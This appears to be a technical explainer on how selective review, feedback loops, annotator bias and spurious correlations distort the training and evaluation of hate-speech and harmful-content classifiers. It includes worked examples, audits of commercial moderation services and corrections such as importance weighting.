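In the log, half of the posts with a listed insult are harmful, as are a tenth of those with the coded phrase, and both rates match the platform's. But posts with a listed insult make up 79% of the log and only 2% of the platform, so harmful posts make up 41% of the log, compared with 1.9% of the platform.

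Suppose a classifier flags listed insults and nothing else. It catches 900 of the 940 harmful posts in the log, a recall of about 96%, but only 1,000 of the 1,890 on the platform, or 53%. Its precision is 50% in both, since all the posts it flags come from one row of the table. Its false positive rate is higher in the log, where it flags two-thirds of the harmless posts, compared with 1% on the platform.

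In principle, this kind of selection harms training less than it harms measurement. A flexible model with enough labels can learn the right rate for each row, whatever the mix. A model too simple to fit every row will fit the insults at the expense of other rows, because the review rates give a post with a listed insult 18 times as much influence on the average loss as a post with the coded phrase. Weighting each label by the inverse of its propensity would undo this. Some rows may also have too few labels. A random sample of 90 ordinary posts will contain no harmful example about 91% of the time, so the classifier will probably learn that such posts are never harmful.

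*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a real dataset of tweets from Nigerian users, shows a similar pattern. The researchers first picked 1,607 training tweets using lists of hateful terms and of groups that are often targeted. They then trained a classifier on these, ran it on 100 million tweets and had annotators label 100 from the top tenth of its scores. They repeated this 25 times, retraining each time, and added another 2,405 examples. For comparison, annotators also labelled almost 30,000 random tweets, of which 49 were hateful.

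Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword set contained none of the search terms, compared with 94% of those in the random sample. A classifier that had learned little more than the list of terms could therefore do well on the keyword set and miss nearly all the hateful tweets on Nigerian Twitter.

The models' average AUPRC was 74% on held-out selected tweets and 21% on the random sample. Much of this gap must come from prevalence, because more than a quarter of the selected tweets were hateful, compared with 0.16% of the random ones. But the choice of training examples also affected performance. When training sets had the same size and the same share of hateful tweets, models trained on the more varied set, which the classifier had helped to choose, did better on the random sample.

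Public research datasets have the same weakness because random sampling is expensive. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* notes that random sampling gives representative coverage but is very inefficient, since fewer than 3% of Twitter posts are hateful. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hate speech. Existing models had an average AUPRC of 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Lower prevalence again explains part of the difference, but the researchers also found that academic datasets emphasise different groups from those that users attack most often. In the German sample, for example, 66% of hate speech had a political target.

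### When the reason for review is not in the data

Suppose that, of the 8,000 posts with the coded phrase, reviewers now see 400 that were selected because users reported them. Users report posts that upset them, and 240 of the 400 turn out to be harmful. The log shows a harm rate of 60% for the phrase, but the true rate across all 8,000 posts is still 10%.

Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

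P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | X)

Reviewers saw 240 of the 800 harmful posts, or 30%, but only 5% of all posts with the phrase. The logged harm rate is therefore 0.10 × 0.30 / 0.05 = 0.60. Of the 7,600 unreviewed posts, 560 are harmful, or about 7%.

The people who reported these posts had information that the classifier lacks. Perhaps the phrase appeared in the middle of a quarrel, or its target recognised the sender. If X contains only the text of the post, a harmful use and a harmless use can look identical. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call such unrecorded features U and explain that removing the bias would require adjusting for both X and U. A company can't do this directly if it never recorded U. More labels of the same kind don't help, because the logged rate would still be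 60% with four million reported posts instead of 400.

A classifier that learns this rate and flags everything with at least a 50% chance of harm will flag all 8,000 posts. Its developers will expect about 4,800 of them to be harmful, but only 800 will be. The better users are at spotting harmful uses of the phrase, the further the logged rate rises above the true rate.

The logged rate will instead be too low if harmful uses of the phrase circulate mostly among people who approve of them and outsiders report innocent uses by mistake. The log alone doesn't show whether the rate is too high or too low.

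So far, training has used only the reviewed posts. A developer could instead count every unreviewed post as harmless because nobody complained about it. The phrase would then have 240 harmful posts out of 8,000, a rate of 3%. The true rate is 10%, so this estimate is too low, while ignoring the unreviewed posts gives 60%, which is too high. Counting unreviewed posts as harmless biases the rate even when review depends only on X. In the original example, it would have given the phrase a rate of 0.5%, whereas ignoring them gave the correct 10%.

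*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies a similar problem in medicine, where some datasets count patients without a test result as healthy. Because doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, a model trained on such data may recommend fewer tests for women and reinforce the gap. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) finds that an algorithm typically inherits this kind of bias if it learns to predict the human decision itself, or if its developers assume a negative outcome for everyone the decision-maker did not select. Other kinds of training can reverse the bias. For example, reviewers see few posts containing the coded phrase, yet a classifier trained only on reviewed posts is too likely to flag them. Correcting for hidden selection requires extra information, such as differences between decision-makers who handle similar cases.

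### Posts that had no chance of review

Most methods for correcting selection bias require overlap, the condition that every kind of item in the target data had some chance of being labelled. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is rarely reasonable to assume when labels are selective. Cases that never get a label are often ones that seemed easy to the decision-maker. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so the data may never show whether they would have returned to court.

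A fixed threshold on a platform has the same effect. If the system never sends low-scoring posts to reviewers, and users don't report them, those posts have a propensity of zero. Chang and Wiens call the result of such sharp cut-offs "holes" in the training data.

A low propensity is a much smaller problem than a propensity of zero because more data can make up for it. At a review rate of 0.1%, the 90,000 ordinary posts in the example yield 90 labels, which is too few to learn from, but a hundred logs of the same size would yield 9,000. At a review rate of zero, no number of logs would yield any labels for ordinary posts. A classifier that gives these posts a 0.1% chance of being harmful would then fit the log as well as one that gives them a 20% chance, and either classifier's scores for 90% of the platform would be extrapolations.

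How much harm goes unreviewed depends on the classifier and on how far down the ranking reviewers can go. For Nigerian Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewing the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch 60% of hateful tweets, and that reviewing the top 10% would catch 76%. About a quarter of hateful tweets would still be in the unreviewed 90%. These estimates rest on only 49 hateful tweets. Reviewing even the top 1% would require people to read about 9,200 tweets a day for one fairly small market.

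De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some missing labels using the decision-makers' own judgement. If experts consistently make the same decision about a kind of case, their prediction can be used as the true label. This is sensible when a knowledgeable person has looked at each case and the agreement reflects expertise. It suits moderation less well, because often nobody has looked at a low-scoring post and only the earlier classifier's score is available.

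### Two rounds of retraining

Reviewers' decisions train the next classifier, which then helps choose what reviewers see. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* calls this a "human-technology feedback loop" and describes it as vital to keeping the company's systems current. The loop helps with kinds of content that continue to reach reviewers, but it can also keep the company from noticing other kinds.

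Suppose the company trains a classifier on the original log of 2,290 reviewed posts, in which selection depended only on content. The classifier learns a harm rate of about 50% for listed insults, 10% for the coded phrase and, most likely, zero for everything else. Another 100,000 posts then arrive with the same make-up. The company can still review only 2,290 of them, and it chooses those with the highest scores. Reviewers therefore see all 2,000 posts with a listed insult, 290 with the coded phrase and no others.

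By the company's measures, this is an improvement. The share of reviewed posts that are harmful rises from 41% to 45%, so reviewers waste less time. But when the company retrains on the new log, it has no labels for 90% of what people post, so overlap has disappeared even though nobody decided to stop checking those posts.

The loss is small at first, because only 90 of these posts are harmful. It grows when people whose posts are removed start using different words, though some will stop posting insults or leave. Suppose that after the second retraining, half of the posts that would have contained a listed insult use a new spelling that the classifier doesn't recognise. The last two rows of the table show the recall of a classifier that flags both listed insults and the coded phrase.

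| | First log | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed-insult posts reviewed | 1,800 of 2,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Coded-phrase posts reviewed | 400 of 8,000 | 290 of 8,000 | 1,290 of 8,000 |
| Other posts reviewed | 90 of 90,000 | 0 of 90,000 | 0 of 91,000 |
| Harmful posts in the log | 940 | 1,029 | 629 |
| Harmful posts on the platform | 1,890 | 1,890 | 1,890 |
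| Recall in the log | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall on the platform | 95% | 95% | 69% |

The number of harmful posts in the log falls by 39% between the last two columns, even though the platform contains as much harm as before. The company might wrongly conclude that enforcement is working. A third retraining won't help, since none of the 1,000 posts with the new spelling has a label.

This example leaves out user reports, which can break the loop by bringing unfamiliar posts to reviewers. But reports introduce the hidden selection described above, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders to report it. The example also assumes that reviewers see only the very top of the ranking. When *NaijaHate* sampled from the top tenth of its classifier's scores, the loop made the data more varied. Of the hateful tweets sampled this way, 72.5% contained none of the original search terms,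 compared with 7.5% of those in the keyword set. Using a classifier to choose its own training examples can therefore turn up new kinds of harm if the selection reaches far enough down the ranking.

Lykouris and Weng trace the problem to how systems value a review. A review can correct the decision about one post and improve decisions about later posts of the same type. Rules based only on the first benefit send too few posts to review when the classifier still has a lot to learn about them. Their proposed algorithm sets aside some reviews for learning.

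Removing harmful posts can bias even a random sample if it is drawn afterward. *NaijaHate* treats its hate speech prevalence of 0.16% as a lower bound because Twitter may have deleted some hateful tweets before the data was collected, though the paper suspects that Twitter removed few. A platform can avoid this gap by sampling posts at upload, before its classifiers act.

When a model supplies the labels, its mistakes can go directly into the training data. TikTok trains its live models on the large models' confident labels and, as Chen and colleagues explain, also uses those labels to help measure how common violations are. Asking a second model to check the first adds little, because the models usually agree. Instead, quality staff check a sample of the confident labels at the same rate as human labels, and TikTok adds corrections from appeals to the training data.

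Such checks matter because errors can be concentrated in particular groups. In a test on sexually suggestive content, TikTok's most advanced labelling system wrongly flagged 8.6% of harmless videos overall, but 13.2% in the language group where it performed worst. Those figures cover all of its labels, including low-confidence ones. If similar errors got past the checks, the live models would learn to flag more harmless videos in that language.

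Appeals may be a weak safeguard if few reach a human reviewer. Meta employees said in November 2026 that users now find it harder to get wrongful removals fixed, as Harrison Dupré reported. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional and says people can appeal.

### Why a held-out test set looks fine

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled examples kept out of training. This catches memorisation, but it can't catch selection bias if the test examples come from the same log. A random tenth of the first log contains about 229 posts, and nearly four-fifths of them have a listed insult. The classifier that flags only listed insults will again show a recall of about 96%. If the coded posts were reviewed because users reported them, a classifier that gives them a score of 0.6 will look perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the coded posts in the test set are harmful too.

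A larger test set of logged labels makes the estimated error rate more precise but doesn't solve this. As Chen, Li and Mao point out, the error rate on labelled data approaches P(Y ≠ f(X) | S = 1) as the data grow, where f(X) is the classifier's decision. The company needs P(Y ≠ f(X)), the error rate on all posts.

De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only those have data on whether the child later went into care outside the home. The researchers built a partly artificial version of the data in which call workers correctly dismissed every referral whose estimated chance of investigation was 90% or less. A model trained on the remaining referrals did badly on the dismissed ones, but the researchers could see this only after adding dismissed cases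 to the test data. In the real data, the model already gave fairly low risk scores to the referrals that workers confidently dismissed. Selective labels therefore don't always cause a large error, but testing only on labelled cases won't reveal whether they have.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in hospital data on 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn or another fatal event occurred. Some models that ranked the remaining patients about equally well gave these 1,429 substantially different probabilities of recovery. The researchers compared the models with experts' estimates, which may themselves be wrong. But if two models give the same patient very different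 chances, at least one must be badly off, and testing them on patients with known outcomes may not show which.

Without further assumptions, the log can only give a range for a classifier's performance. D'Amour explains how to find this range by assuming the worst, and then the best, about the cases with unknown outcomes. In the first log, the worst case for the insult-only classifier is that the 200 unreviewed posts it flags are all harmless and the other 97,510 unreviewed posts are all harmful, which gives a recall of 0.9%. The best case is the reverse, which gives 96.5%. The recall measured in the log, about 96%, is close to the top of this range. Even a small random sample of the unreviewed posts would narrow the range, while more labels for posts with a listed insult would barely change it.

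## How do hidden common causes and annotators' judgements mislead a classifier?

A random sample of posts would remove selection bias, but a classifier trained on it could still learn to flag the wrong posts. If people on a site mostly mention immigrants in hostile arguments, the word "immigrants" predicts harm there, even though the word is harmless. If reviewers misread a dialect as rude, its grammar predicts the label they record but not actual harm. Ordinary training picks up both links because using them reduces the average loss on the training data.

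### The causes of a recorded label

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In a graph for logged labels, the source site has arrows to topic, conversational context and annotator, because each site attracts its own discussions and has its own reviewers. Topic and context have arrows to content, since they influence what people write. Content and context have arrows to true harm. Content, the annotator and any context the annotator can see have arrows to the recorded label.

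Annotators can't observe harm directly, so no arrow runs from true harm to the recorded label. They read the content and form a judgement, which may be wrong if they lack context or misapply the policy. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message that asks a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats". An annotator who sees only the text can't tell whether it came from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

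Missing context also makes a classifier unreliable on new sites. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a condition for the link between content and label to carry over to new data. Given the content and the recorded background variables, knowing which dataset an item came from must not help predict its label. The message about the chats fails this condition if strangers send it more often on one site than on another and nobody recorded the sender. Back-door adjustment, covered later, relies on recording such common causes.

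Confounding, selection and label error can all produce the same log. Suppose a company has labels for 600 posts that contain the word "gay" and 600 that do not. Reviewers marked 30% of the first group (180 posts) and 10% of the second (60 posts) as harmful. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for the 30%.

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | The posts come from two sites. On the hostile site, 35% of posts are harmful with or without the word, and on the friendly site 5% are. The hostile site supplied 500 of the posts with the word and 100 of the others. | Compare posts within each site, or add data from sites where the word is used differently |
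| Selection | Only 10% of all posts with the word are harmful, but users report the harmful ones almost four times as often. | Label a random sample |
| Label error | Only 60 of the 600 posts with the word are harmful, but reviewers also marked 120 harmless ones. | Review the posts again, with more context or clearer instructions |

A company that chooses the wrong remedy may see no improvement. If the cause is confounding, a random sample from the same two sites will show the same 30%. If the cause is label error, the same reviewers will repeat their mistakes on the random sample. If the cause is not label error, a second review would only confirm the labels. Real logs probably contain some of each problem, so a company may need all three remedies.

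### From correlation to shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that helps a classifier on its training data but is not what makes content harmful. Civil Comments, a widely used collection of about two million comments from news sites, contains many possible shortcuts, such as mentions of Black identity. In the subset used by *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), annotators labelled about 28% of comments mentioning Black identity as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) gives about 20% and 8% for a larger subset, and the ratio is about 2.5 in both.

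The odds of toxicity are 28 to 72 for comments that mention Black identity and 11 to 89 overall, so a mention multiplies the odds by about 3.1. If a classifier treats the mention as independent evidence, a comment that otherwise has a 40% chance of being toxic gets a score of 68%, which takes it over a threshold of 50%. A classifier that recognized every insult and threat might not need the mention. But identity terms are easier to detect than sarcasm, so a classifier that interprets the rest of the comment poorly will give the term more weight.

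Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a shortcut like this in OpenAI's moderation classifier. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, they report that the model could label the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own. The training data contained 21 examples with the phrase, and 17 of them were undesired, so a rule that flagged every example with the phrase would have been right on 81% of them. The four safe examples included a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail. Markov and colleagues offer the imbalance only as a possible explanation, since they did not retrain the model with a different mix to check.

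They looked for shortcuts by deleting words from training examples until the model's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. They checked the remaining fragments against other companies' classifiers and keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were truly unsafe. That figure may be too high, because those classifiers could have learned the same shortcuts.

Human testers also found that the model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of short tweets. Here the source site, Twitter, was the common cause of both the hashtags and the high rate of hate. Testers also found that an earlier version classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI added synthetic examples to weaken these links but could not fully eliminate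 them.

### Annotators as measuring instruments

The error in a harm label depends on who assigned it. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested this with Wikipedia comments, each rated for toxicity by ten crowdworkers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, and tested them against ratings from each group.

On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and they agreed with each other a little less. The table gives the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

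| Classifier trained on | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Women's labels | 47% | 43% |

Changing the test labels shifted recall by four points, compared with one point for changing the training labels. A platform's measured recall could therefore change because different people labelled the test set. The lower recall on women's labels means more misses. Binns and colleagues describe it as more false positives, but they found similar false positive rates for both groups. They used gender because the data were available and did not try to draw general conclusions about men and women.

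Research on dialect has found larger effects. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the original difference came from the annotators rather than the content.

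Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people whose questionnaire answers showed stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. A classifier trained on their labels would protect Black users less and remove more of their posts. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because raising it would let through more abuse and lowering it would flag more posts in dialect.

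The size of such effects is hard to measure because researchers rarely know what dialect a writer speaks. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimated dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) studied how raters' identities affect their labels, using 25,500 news comments, a third of which mentioned African American identity and a third LGBTQ identity. The study used the Perspective API to control how many of the comments were toxic. If Perspective overestimates the toxicity of comments that mention identity terms, this could have affected which comments were included.

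A change of reviewers can also look like a change in users' behaviour. The recorded rate of harm is

recorded rate = true rate × P(marked | harmful) + (1 − true rate) × P(marked | harmless)

Suppose 10% of posts in a dialect are harmful and every team of reviewers marks 90% of those as harmful. One team also marks 5% of the harmless posts, so it labels 13.5% of all posts harmful. Another team marks 20% of the harmless posts, so it labels 27% harmful. If the company moves the work from the first team to the second, the recorded rate of harm doubles although the posts are the same. A policy change can produce the same jump, but then the true labels have also changed and the new records may be correct. A company can distinguish a change of team from a change of policy only if it stores the team and the policy version with each label.

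OpenAI tried to reduce label error with detailed instructions, regular discussions of borderline cases and audits. It also split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to check the labels in the other half. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of the disputed labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items. This cross-check can catch occasional slips but is much less likely to catch a bias that most annotators share, because both models will learn the bias and reproduce the faulty labels.

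### What an audit of commercial classifiers found

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, looked for these problems in five commercial moderation services. They sent over five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The table gives results for two of them, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. Hate in Civil Comments is mostly explicit. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and much of its hate is implicit, meaning it demeans a group without slurs or open insults.

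| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

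All five services missed more hate on ToxiGen. OpenAI's last figure is probably too low, because its published accuracy of 70.3% on this balanced dataset implies that it missed about 54% of the hate. Some of the misses came from the thresholds. Perspective ranked a random hateful item above a random harmless one 83% of the time on ToxiGen, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also produced more false positives.

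To test whether the services relied on identity terms, the researchers replaced a term for a dominant group with one for a marginalised group in otherwise unchanged sentences. This kept topic and context almost the same, so any change in score had to come mainly from the term. Using "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while terms for Latino people often lowered it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall, but "gay" was still among the words that contributed most to its false positives.

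Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up between 6% and 27% of each service's false positives. Counter-speech, which challenges hate and often quotes it, made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed slurs made up as much as 10%. Of the hateful items the services missed, 19% to 28% were implicit hate. The services seem to have missed some of these because they contained positive words such as "lucky" and "brave".

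These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech. Some of the errors may have been mistakes in the datasets' labels. The readers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless.

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) found the largest differences between groups for sexual orientation, which fits the audit's result for "gay", but it ranked the services differently, with Google's the fairest of four and OpenAI's the least fair. One of its main measures compares how often a service flags comments about each group, whether or not the flags are correct. A service that flags almost everything does well on this measure, and in the audit Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

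Newer models still have trouble with harmless posts that resemble hate. Sabadin and colleagues tested two large guard models on HateCheck, a set of short test cases, and its multilingual version. In English, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 26% of the harmless look-alikes and missed 9% of implicit hate. PolyGuard missed under 1% of implicit hate but flagged 61% of the look-alikes. Both models ranked hate above look-alikes much better than a word list did, but they were close to chance in romanised Hindi and only slightly better in Arabic. Their developers built them to check requests to chatbots rather than to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds competing systems.

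### Finding shortcuts nobody has listed

The audit could test only the identity terms that its researchers thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses a language model to suggest possible shortcuts. The model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short program, such as one that checks whether a comment mentions a religion. On Civil Comments, it proposed 1,695 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty programs left 223. Statistical tests then selected patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another, and the method kept the best ten.

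A pattern can predict the label without influencing the classifier, so the next step tests for that influence. The method first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different. If so, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

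All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models trained as toxicity classifiers. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, although the method had no access to identity labels. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's toxicity score by 49 points. This drop is an upper limit on the effect of those terms, because each edit removed every listed pattern in a comment at once.

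Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer of BERT on data in which each pattern appeared equally often with toxic and non-toxic labels. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the non-toxic comments about any of eight identity groups, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier method that relied on hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, so the automatically found patterns worked about as well.

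Some of the patterns may not have been spurious. The pattern with the largest effect, 67 points, was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often what makes a comment toxic. A human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments still deserved their original label, but a comment can become milder and still be toxic, in which case a lower score is reasonable. The method shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but someone who knows the policy still has to decide whether it should.

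In a check on film reviews, by contrast, none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut, even though words such as "terrible" and "excellent" strongly predicted whether a review was positive. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as evidence that the test can distinguish a shortcut from a real signal, but there is a simpler explanation. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, so the score should barely change even if the classifier relies heavily on such words.

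### When a correlated word carries real information

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlations alone can't show which features are spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" could disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, while the correlation with "amazing" would disappear only if the word changed its meaning. A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it overall. If "not" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, it predicts nothing by itself, but adding it to a sentence can reverse the label.

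Even a feature that adds no information of its own can be worth keeping when labels are scarce. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows why with a small example, adapted here to moderation. Suppose a comment's harmfulness is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ measures open insults and z₂ measures coded abuse. Mentions of a group are s = z₁ + αz₂, where α describes how closely these mentions go with coded abuse. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

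Without s, the model learns to predict 2z₁ and gives coded abuse no weight, because the training example contains none. With s, it can fit the example using smaller weights and learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The error per unit of coded abuse is 2 without s and |α − 2| with it, so keeping s helps if α is between 0 and 4. At α = 1.5 the error falls from 2 to 0.5, but at α = −1 it rises to 3. The training example doesn't show which case applies. In an experiment with images, removing a spurious feature reduced accuracy less as the training set grew, because the model could learn more from the features that mattered.

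Khani and Liang also trained a toxicity classifier on 500 labelled Wikipedia comments and hid 17 identity terms from it. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but among comments containing "gay", it rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect bad labels. Annotators had marked a comment of the form "username is gay" as toxic, which Khani and Liang consider a sign of bias. But the comment could also have been a taunt aimed at another editor, and the text alone isn't enough to tell.

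Whether hiding "gay" is worthwhile depends on what share of the comments containing it are toxic. If the changes in accuracy were the same on another platform, hiding the term would reduce errors on those comments whenever fewer than about 32% of them were toxic. If the platform considered a missed toxic comment ten times as bad as a false positive, hiding it would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 4.5% were toxic.

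## Can reweighting the logged examples correct the bias?

Reweighting uses each reviewed post to represent similar posts that nobody reviewed. If reviewers saw one in 20 posts with a coded phrase, each post they saw counts 20 times. This corrects selection bias when the company knows how likely it was to review each kind of post and every kind had some chance of review. If selection depended on information missing from the data, reweighting can make the bias worse. Reweighting is also more reliable for measuring a classifier's errors than for training a neural network, because a large network may end up almost the same with or without the weights.

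### Why a weighted average works

Call the logged data the source and the content on which the classifier will run the target, and write Pₛ and Pₜ for probabilities in each. The importance weight of an item x is

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

An item that is rarer in the log than on the platform gets a weight above 1. The expected weighted loss on the source, summed over all content x and both labels y, is

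Σ Pₛ(x) Pₛ(y | x) × [Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)] × ℓ(f(x), y)

The two Pₛ(x) terms cancel, which leaves

Σ Pₜ(x) Pₛ(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

If Pₛ(y | x) equals Pₜ(y | x), this is the expected loss on the target. A company can therefore estimate its classifier's error on the whole platform using only labels from the log. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces this use of weights to Shimodaira (2000).

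The derivation needs two conditions. First, P(Y | X) must be the same in the source and the target, which rules out concept shift and selection on hidden information. Second, Pₛ(x) must be above zero wherever Pₜ(x) is. Without this overlap, the log has no examples of some target posts to reweight.

When the source is the reviewed part of the target, Bayes' rule turns the weight into

w(x) = P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x)

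The numerator is the same for every post, so it cancels out of ratios such as recall. Each post's weight can therefore be 1 divided by its propensity.

### Where the weights come from

The best source for a post's propensity, meaning its probability of being selected for review, is a record made when the company chose the post. If the system sends a random 5% of posts with a certain phrase to reviewers, it can store 0.05 with each label. Propensities are harder to reconstruct later. A fixed threshold produces only propensities of 0 and 1, and nobody knows the exact chance that users will report a given post.

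If the propensity is unknown, or the target is another site or a later month, a developer can train a second classifier to distinguish source items from target items. This requires target content but no harm labels for it. If the second classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an item a probability g of coming from the target, the item's weight is g / (1 − g), which is 4 when g is 0.8. When g is close to 1, small errors in it can change the weight greatly, since a g of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a g of 0.999 gives a weight of 999.

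Kimura and Hino note that estimates of this ratio become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that, for text and images, the ratio also has to describe changes in every feature, even if only a few affect the label. For example, if an app update changes how posts are formatted, the weights may vary widely for a reason unrelated to harm. The paper instead calculates weights from features a model has learned for predicting the label. This should make the weights more stable, but features learned from old labels may leave out what distinguishes a new kind of harm.

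Estimated weights had mixed effects in *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), which used unrepresentative surveys to predict how people would vote. In one experiment, the weights raised the macro F1 of a CatBoost classifier from 0.089 to 0.165, but fine-tuned language models still did much better.

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the class:

w(y) = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y)

The derivation is the same, except that P(X | Y) has to stay constant instead of P(Y | X). The company knows the share of harmful content in its training data but not in the new data. Black Box Shift Estimation, a method that Kimura and Hino describe, infers the new share from the classifier's own flags. With two classes and a new prevalence π, the share of content flagged is recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π), so

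π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 3% of new posts. The estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%. If 10% of the training data were harmful, harmful examples get a weight of about 0.22 and harmless ones about 1.09. When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the estimate. If the classifier flagged 1.1% of posts, the estimate would be 0.11%, but it would fall to zero if the false positive rate were really 1.1%.

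### Weighting the review log

In the invented example of 100,000 posts, the platform reviewed 90% of posts with a listed insult, 5% of posts with a coded phrase and 0.1% of the rest. The weights are therefore 1.11, 20 and 1,000.

| Kind of post | Reviewed | Weight | Posts represented | Harmful in the log | Harmful after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed insult | 1,800 | 1.11 | 2,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
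| Coded phrase | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 40 | 800 |
| Neither | 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 0.09 on average | 90 on average |

Without weights, the classifier that flags only listed insults appears to have a recall of 96%. The expected weighted counts give 1,000 / 1,890, or 53%, which is its true recall on the platform.

Label-shift weights would not have helped here. They give every harmful post the same weight, so the estimated recall would have stayed at 96%. The log and the platform differ in what their harmful posts look like as well as in how many they have.

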